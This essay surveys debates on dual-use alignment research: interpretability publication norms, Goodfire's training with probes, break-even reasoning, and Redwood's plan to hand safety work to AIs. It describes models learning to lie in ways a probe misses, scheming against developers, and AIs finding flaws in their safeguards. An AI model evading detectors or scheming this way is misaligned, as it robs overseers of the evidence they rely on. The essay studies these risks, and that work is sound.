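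They give the example of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. This makes individual neurons hard to interpret. A breakthrough on superposition could help researchers understand language models much better, and might also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power. Results this important are rare, so a few publishing decisions will have most of the impact. Someone who has published five minor findings without harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

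Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that whether to publish should be decided case by case, by comparing how easily the work advances alignment with how much it could advance capabilities. They think basic insights into how networks work are the riskiest, methods for detecting things inside a model are less risky, and another example of a known mechanism is hardly risky. They recommend showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

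There are also intermediate options, such as posting on the Alignment Forum, which reaches a higher proportion of safety researchers than a conference paper does. This may not hold if a post goes viral, as happened with work on grokking by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind. Grokking is when a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples.

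Anthropic already does something similar. Olah, who works there, wrote that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe, so outsiders can't check or copy its judgements.

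### Does interpretability need special caution?

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought they were worrying about small things. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing helps interpretability relatively more. The commenter agreed that researchers should hold back a result if they have a specific reason to think it dangerous, as some nuclear physicists did. But the same rule applies to any research, and a vague sense that understanding might be useful is not a specific reason. Many people are already trying hard to get more out of training, so someone who isn't trying is unlikely to manage it by accident.

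Another commenter answered that anyone trying to build AGI as fast as possible would want to hire Olah. The commenter also guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, even though almost no individual accounts for even 0.1% of that progress. No calculation supports the 10%, but the effect would be large. If powerful AI were five years away, 10% faster progress would bring it about five and a half months closer, more than Habryka's estimate for the whole ChatGPT release. The commenter thought a change of this size could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%.

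The first commenter agreed that norms could have a substantial effect, but thought they would affect interpretability as well as capabilities, and that the proposed norms would do more harm than good. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about which field secrecy would hurt more.

A third commenter doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of progress. Researchers who understood AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, well enough to rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program would have learned a great deal about building powerful AI, and the commenter thought alignment needs about this much understanding. On this view, neural-network theory can't be split into alignment and capabilities any more than quantum mechanics can be split into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. If so, Hobbhahn and Chan's test is hard to use, because people may not learn whether a finding helps alignment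 or capabilities more until years after its publication.

Others thought the choice of project could still make a difference. In the discussion of H3, one participant argued that exploratory research mostly helps capabilities, because capabilities problems are easier and more people work on them. They preferred research aimed at a model's values, such as activation additions, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. Someone else pointed out that the easiness of capabilities problems doesn't quite support this argument, because if there are already many ways to make models stronger, one more may add little, while a first workable approach to a hard problem could be very valuable.

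Nanda also cared more about which projects people choose than about how they publish them. He wrote that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that included academics who are excited about capabilities, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard for such a field. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne made the related argument that academics will publish something whatever happens, so it is better to interest them in interpretability than to leave them doing capabilities work.

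### Soares's closed network

Nate Soares of MIRI had argued for more secrecy earlier that spring, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research and thinks it is some of the best incremental safety work that many people can do. But he expects that if the field makes enough progress to matter, researchers will find serious capability improvements before they make anyone safe. He therefore thinks they will have to start working in private before they reach that point. He would like a network across several organisations whose members share their findings freely and promise not to use them to advance the capabilities frontier.

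Soares concedes that secrecy slows research and would hinder the growth of a field he wants to grow. In 2023 he didn't think the field was close to dangerous insights, and he said that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with research that is openly about capabilities. He also accepts that publishing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve humanity's chances, although he suspects that it doesn't. He left the researchers to weigh the trade-off.

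It is hard to see how interpretability researchers would know when to stop publishing. Soares wants them to go private before they make the important discoveries, but if Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few findings have most of the effect, researchers could publish harmless results for a long time and have little warning before an important one.

LessWrong user 1a3orn thought that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine one big insight solving interpretability. Cars and software libraries improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them, and interpretability tools may improve the same way. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities being six months more advanced in five years if everyone who trained a network could easily look inside it, and did. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers hold back, the teams left working in the open, and moving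 fastest, will be the ones that don't expect alignment problems.

Supporters of selective sharing suggested non-disclosure agreements (legally binding or honour-based), a central list of trusted people, and a forum off the public internet. James Payor, who thought researchers were publishing far too much, proposed invitation-only workshops and a version of LessWrong where writers choose who can read each post. When asked how this would work outside a single organisation, Payor said he mostly meant keeping findings within one research group and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations.

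A large company has enough staff to check a result and build on it without telling anyone else. An independent researcher may have no colleagues, and usually needs public work to get noticed by the people who could let them into a trusted circle. But large companies don't fit easily into Soares's network either, because they could often profit from the results they keep secret. One commenter noted that Anthropic was then the biggest publisher of interpretability research and had not promised to avoid advancing capabilities.

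### Choosing what a model learns

Using interpretability tools in training raises a different problem, which secrecy would not solve. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) how it wants to guide training with these tools, an approach it calls intentional design.

Training normally works by showing a model an example, calculating how its weights should change for the model to do better on it (the gradient), and making a small change in that direction. The model learns everything the example teaches, including things the developer doesn't want. Goodfire illustrates this with a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

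To see these lessons separately, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features with labels such as "pirate speech". Each feature corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's internal activations. At each token (a word or piece of a word), Goodfire computes *a*(*v* · *g*), where *a* is how active the feature is and *g* is the gradient at that point, then averages over the text. This average measures how strongly the example acts on each feature. The features in the pirate text included encouraging language and a habit of starting sentences with "So".

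A developer who wants the model to learn only the maths can't just delete the pirate direction from the gradient. Training on the examples still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says there are algorithms that avoid this problem. Eventually it would like a language model to use a written set of principles to decide what the model being trained should learn from each example.

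The main objection is that training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool stop working. Suppose developers build a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect when the model is lying. They then penalise the model whenever the probe detects a lie. The model might stop lying, or it might learn to lie in a way the probe misses, leaving the developers with the same problem and no working detector. Critics on LessWrong call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

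Goodfire agrees that simple versions fail like this, but says that fairly simple changes have held up in its experiments. In its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), a probe supplies the reward for reinforcement learning but reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can change the activations the probe reads only by writing different text. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is good evidence that the objection doesn't apply to every kind of training on a probe, but it is weaker evidence about deception, because a capable model might learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy too.

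Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. The company admits that its tools may all rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information, which would make the test less independent.

Some critics were not satisfied. One argued that choosing between parts of a gradient works only if people understand all the parts, since otherwise the pressure to learn unwanted behaviour shifts to the parts they don't understand. Another participant, who had no opinion on Goodfire, thought training on a system's internal states could be done well, and wanted a theory that could distinguish good versions from bad ones. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward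 system seems to respond to beliefs, which are internal states, and compassion doesn't wear off with age. This example shows that a robust version may be possible, but not how to build one in a neural network.

People can describe the same technique differently depending on what they want from it. Training a model to hallucinate less is alignment work, since developers and users want true answers. It is also product engineering, because customers will pay for a more reliable model. And if the training uses a detector that developers were relying on to judge whether the model could be trusted, it removes safety evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed using interpretability as a test set in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A test set is useful only if developers keep it out of training. Hobbhahn and Chan had a similar worry about publishing, since a company that can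 read about a detector can train against it.

Goodfire's aims also fall under both labels. It expects intentional design to help align models and to let them learn from fewer examples, by turning written feedback into specific changes inside the network.

### Evidence from leading models

Supporters of interpretability can now point to improvements beyond H3 and Hyena, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, gives several. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method for explaining a network's decisions. Later work on the internal structure of language models improved ways of steering them, and the discovery of register tokens (extra inputs that a network can use as working space) improved transformers for images.

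If image classifiers count, the 2013 result is a counterexample to Chan's claim that no such advance had reached the state of the art. But none of these examples shows that interpretability made a particular frontier language model more capable. Goodfire's work on hallucinations is more direct evidence that the tools can improve a language model, but the company says its techniques are at an early stage. It also says its ideas for keeping interpretability useful as a test need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

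Leading companies keep many details of their training private, so a lack of public examples is only weak evidence that interpretability hasn't helped them. They may also need it more in the future. One commenter on Soares's post said that most advances had come from trying changes to see what worked. But the commenter had heard an argument that this gets expensive as models grow, which might lead researchers to look to interpretability for ideas.

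Nanda has become less hopeful about mechanistic interpretability's most ambitious goal. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he thinks researchers probably won't reach a deep and reliable understanding of AI systems before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level ones. If he is right, the discoveries that Soares wanted to keep secret may come too late to help or harm. More modest tools would still be useful, and there would still be a risk that developers train against their own detectors.

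## Choosing projects and jobs when work does both

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows how the arguments about RLHF and interpretability will turn out. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a LessWrong post, starts from the position that most projects do both kinds of work in different proportions, and suggests comparing how much a technique shortens timelines with how much it improves the chance of success. On this view, RLHF speeds up AI too much for the alignment it provides, because it helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

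### When a project breaks even

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that losing a year of preparation adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that every day counts equally. A project that brings powerful AI 5 days closer then adds 2 × 5/365 points of risk, or about 0.03. It breaks even if it also cuts risk by 0.03 points. Five days is a realistic effect for one person, judging by Christiano's guess about his own work.

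Two people can agree on the 5-day speed-up and still disagree about whether the project is worth doing. If one of them thinks a lost year adds 10 percentage points of risk, the project has to cut risk by at least 0.14 points to be worth doing. They may also disagree about the benefit. People who expect RLHF to fail on powerful AI think even a small speed-up is too much.

Another critic of these trade-offs offered a toy model in which lost time matters a great deal. In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, and people can do 900 of them in parallel, in chunks of 5 years. The other 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years. More recruits would get through the 900 sooner, but they wouldn't shorten the 25-year chunks. So a project that completes some of the parallel work and brings AI closer may do harm even if it advances alignment more than capabilities.

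A project with a good ratio can also have a negligible benefit. Under the same assumption that each lost year adds 2 points of risk, one project might lose 5 days and cut risk by 0.1 points, while another loses an hour and cuts it by 0.002 points. The second has the better ratio, since it cuts about nine times as much risk as it adds, compared with less than four times for the first. But the first lowers risk by about 0.07 points overall, and the second by less than 0.002. Someone who can do only one should do the first.

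Some people would rather not make this calculation. In one LessWrong exchange, a participant thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, because that would rule out RLHF and research on robustness. Another replied that plenty of safety topics, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models, don't make models more capable in general. They agreed that the goal was a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but thought researchers should aim for the smallest possible capabilities externality, since they face competitive pressure and are prone to motivated reasoning. This rule makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but following it would mean rejecting the first of the two imaginary projects, which does more good.

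### Steiner's technology tree

The break-even calculation treats a project's effects as fixed. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, argues that these effects depend on the research around the project. He pictures AI research as a technology tree, like those in strategy games, where each discovery makes the next ones easier. Red and yellow nodes in the tree both stand for superintelligent AI, but only the yellow kind is beneficial. As soon as anyone unlocks either colour, the hastiest researchers start building it, so the goal is for humanity to reach yellow first.

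The other players don't cooperate. Some want to unlock as many nodes as possible, others want profitable green nodes, and a few are rushing towards the nearest superintelligence of either colour. A strong player can take the shortest path to yellow that doesn't pass close to red, while a weak one should work out where the field is heading and do research that will favour yellow once it gets there. A technology is good if unlocking it without any effort would improve the player's chances, given what people already know and how the others will behave.

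Steiner also distinguishes two kinds of dual-use alignment research. Some, such as RLHF, is inherently dual-use because customers want the alignment itself. He finds this kind less worrying, because a method good enough to make a dangerous AI work is presumably good enough to use in a safe one. It could still make larger systems profitable before anyone knows how to make them safe, though. Other research is only a step towards alignment. A researcher might work on robustness to unusual inputs because a later alignment plan needs it, and somebody else could use the result just to make models more capable in new domains. Steiner worries more about safety work that helps make entirely new capabilities possible than about work that makes existing products 5% better.

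A few safety researchers may be able to affect the pace of AI research, even though Steiner puts the ratio of AI workers to alignment workers at about 1,000 to 1. Only 50 or so papers at ICML in 2022 were about robustness in deep learning, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that subfield. Many of the 50 dealt with present-day applications, while someone who takes AGI seriously will choose problems that matter for AGI. Steiner guesses that this reduces the effective number to about 10. If his guess is even roughly right, safety researchers can't assume that the side effects of their work are negligible compared with everyone else's.

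### Advancing a capability on purpose

Most of the arguments so far concern side effects, but a newer dispute is about people who deliberately improve a capability because they think safety depends on it. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety and security nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider what would happen if a company had to hand nearly all safety research and strategy over to AIs. Those AIs would have to align their own successors, deal with outside threats and decide when to build something more powerful. People couldn't check much of this work, so the AIs would need good judgement on questions where they could get little or no feedback from real-world results.

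Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand the job over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum it requires, because they expect more capable AIs to be harder to align and more likely to scheme, meaning to work covertly against their developers. If a model can get better at philosophy or strategy without becoming more capable in general, a weaker and safer model could do the job. They say a rushed handover would be hugely risky and buying more time would be much better.

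One reader who tried to reconstruct the argument imagined a company three months ahead of a reckless rival, with 25 to 125 years of conceptual work to do, or 100 to 500 times as much as it has time for. If people check everything, the AIs might speed the work up tenfold but not a hundredfold, so the company hands the work over to them early. The reader also identified two ways the argument could fail. If the company trains its models until a fixed date, whatever their skills, better conceptual reasoning won't lead it to use a weaker model and may make the one it has better at scheming. If the company never hands the work over, human checking still limits how fast the work can go.

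In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith explains why these questions are hard to delegate. He thinks much alignment research is like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Some of it is closer to philosophy or futurism, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it" and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Researchers at Redwood and Anthropic have built a way to measure this skill, which they call conceptual reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

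| Test | What a model has to do | Items in the index | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position, as an expert would | 1,461 arguments about 560 positions | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 consistency checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

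LMCA uses questions about arguments because experts agree more easily on whether an objection is good than on the answer to a philosophical question. For an earlier version, announced in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, raters scored each objection on seven criteria, including its correctness and how central it was to the position. ACCoRD checks, for example, that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench questions involve situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with copies of itself.

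Random guessing scores zero on the index. The human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly, and Cooper and colleagues estimate the highest achievable score at 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6, though newer models have come out since. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right, so that test leaves little room for improvement.

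Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the LMCA arguments, so more than half of the index depends largely on her judgment, although other raters who independently scored some of the arguments agreed with her much more than the models did. The index also doesn't yet measure whether a model can come up with good arguments of its own. The results are mixed on whether the skill is separate from general capability. Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, wasn't its best on this one. But scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expect LMCA to start to saturate about a year after their August post. If ordinary progress is already closing the gap, a special effort can bring the improvement forward only a little.

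### Whether anyone can advance only the safe part

A critic on LessWrong objected to all plans to accelerate the capabilities that alignment needs. The critic worried first that alignment research and ordinary AI research have the same bottlenecks. AIs are bad at messy conceptual problems and unreliable on tasks with no right answer to check against, and both weaknesses also hold back AIs that try to improve AI. Even a narrow technique might generalise, and a company that saw it work for philosophy could try it on something else. Asking models to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, and it helped lead to reasoning models.

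Faster progress would also hurt projects that mainly need time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power. The critic didn't expect smarter AIs to make up for the lost time, partly because the companies would have the best ones and could use them to lobby against a pause.

The critic also objected that people have to trust an AI before they hand alignment research to it, and current models can be sycophantic or dishonest. This objection would apply even if there were no side effects. The critic expected trust to be a bigger obstacle than skill, which might come anyway as models improve. Direct alignment work, such as stopping models from recognising when they are being tested, would then be at least as useful. A commenter answered that AIs that were better at research would speed up this work too.

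A researcher who had helped build the decision-theory dataset replied that the side effects were not zero but were small, because AI companies already work so hard on general skills that a few outsiders can add little. Philosophy gets less attention, and when this researcher proposed philosophy datasets, people who work on capabilities often said the datasets were too far from what customers use models for. A dataset is also less likely to spread to other fields than a new training technique, so someone worried about generalisation could record philosophers' discussions for models to learn from instead of developing new techniques.

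The critic had objected that conceptual reasoning cannot both be easy to improve and overlap with general capabilities if nobody can easily improve general capabilities any more. The reply compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with few living speakers. One speaker could make models much better at Ainu, and so at debating ethics in Ainu, without making them better at debating ethics in English. In the same way, a model that is good at mathematics may reason badly about decision theory. The researcher had seen older Claude models justify a choice by claiming that 0 is greater than 1. A small amount of training might be enough for them to apply the mathematical skill they already had to decision theory.

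The researcher pointed out that ordinary capabilities work already makes models more helpful with alignment. Claude Opus 5.5 is much better at empirical safety research than Opus 4.1 was. Such improvements will keep helping only while models stay about as aligned as they are now. The critic was thinking of a later stage, when people can no longer check the work and need much stronger reasons to trust the model.

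The researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies aren't trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it. A small outside group could make a real difference to these skills because nobody else is working on them. This is a better reason for caution than the effect on timelines, since philosophy also appeals to outsiders because they can make a difference in a neglected area.

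williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, takes this worry further. Current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, williawa argues, and they don't scheme largely because they are bad at the kind of reasoning that Redwood wants to improve. Making them better at it would produce coherent, misaligned agents sooner, while they were still less useful for other safety work than they might have been. Redwood's researchers had themselves called scheming a much more important downside than the effect on timelines, but they expected conceptual reasoning to speed up safety more. Neither prediction has a direct test behind it. The index measures how well models reason, but not what they do with the ability.

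The critic said the argument would be weakened by examples of people improving a narrow skill in language models without finding a method that also worked elsewhere. The researcher didn't say what evidence would weaken the opposing case, and said the decision to work on conceptual reasoning didn't depend much on how far training generalises. The critic wasn't sure that the research would do harm, and mainly wanted people who pursue it to invite criticism and decide in advance how they would handle dangerous findings.

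Market pressure could make some of this work unnecessary. Carlsmith agreed with a commenter that companies will want AI to be good at conceptual thinking because normal science requires it. That demand may not extend to questions that no experiment can settle, where Redwood expects companies to do too little.

### Taking the job

People choosing a career face the same trade-off with more at stake, since a job can last through many projects. In May 2023, a LessWrong post asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. A common answer is that one person turning down such a job changes very little, because someone else will do the work, while taking it teaches skills that safety research needs.

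*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls the first half of that answer a dangerous argument. Markets become nearly efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and machine learning has not reached that point, so good ideas can go unused for some time. Steiner's guess of 10 effective competitors suggests the same. Both objections are strongest for people with unusual ideas about powerful AI, and weaker for a new engineer on a large product team, who is much easier to replace.

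The opposite complaint is that fear of speeding up AI has kept people away from useful work. Someone considering a PhD in machine learning, for example, worried about having to do capabilities research to finish it. A participant in a later discussion thought most such PhDs make no meaningful difference to capabilities, because the next few general improvements will make the research obsolete. Before GPT, many researchers tuned small language networks for particular tasks, and larger general models then overtook them. If that is right, a student can learn the methods without doing much harm, as long as the topic isn't one of the few that advance capabilities. Steiner thinks machine-learning researchers who have just heard about alignment probably need more warnings, while regular readers of LessWrong need more help seeing when dual-use research is worth doing.

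The hardest decision is whether to do safety work inside a company that is building frontier models. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* favours having cautious people there, partly because some techniques with good ratios may be easier to study from inside. But it also says this usually goes wrong when people who join to work on alignment can't find a project with a good ratio and settle for one just good enough to defend to their friends. The post recommends these jobs to people who have many ideas and drop them easily, rather than to people committed to one big idea, because flexible people can keep looking for a better project.

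Someone can join a safety team without accepting that the company should scale up faster to study dangerous models sooner. One participant in these debates found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for scaling faster unpersuasive. They thought researchers should do what works on current models and prepare for stronger ones, partly because deliberately improving capabilities speeds up AI much more than improving them as a side effect does. A candidate could therefore ask whether the team's plans depend on its employer being first to train the next model.

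Some people can now work closely with these companies without joining them. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, a Redwood employee and one from METR, another research organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misalignment. Redwood also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People working from outside still have to decide which projects are worth doing. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes a mentoring programme where newcomers to the field can apply to work with Oesterheld at Redwood on conceptual reasoning, a capability that williawa thinks people should leave alone.
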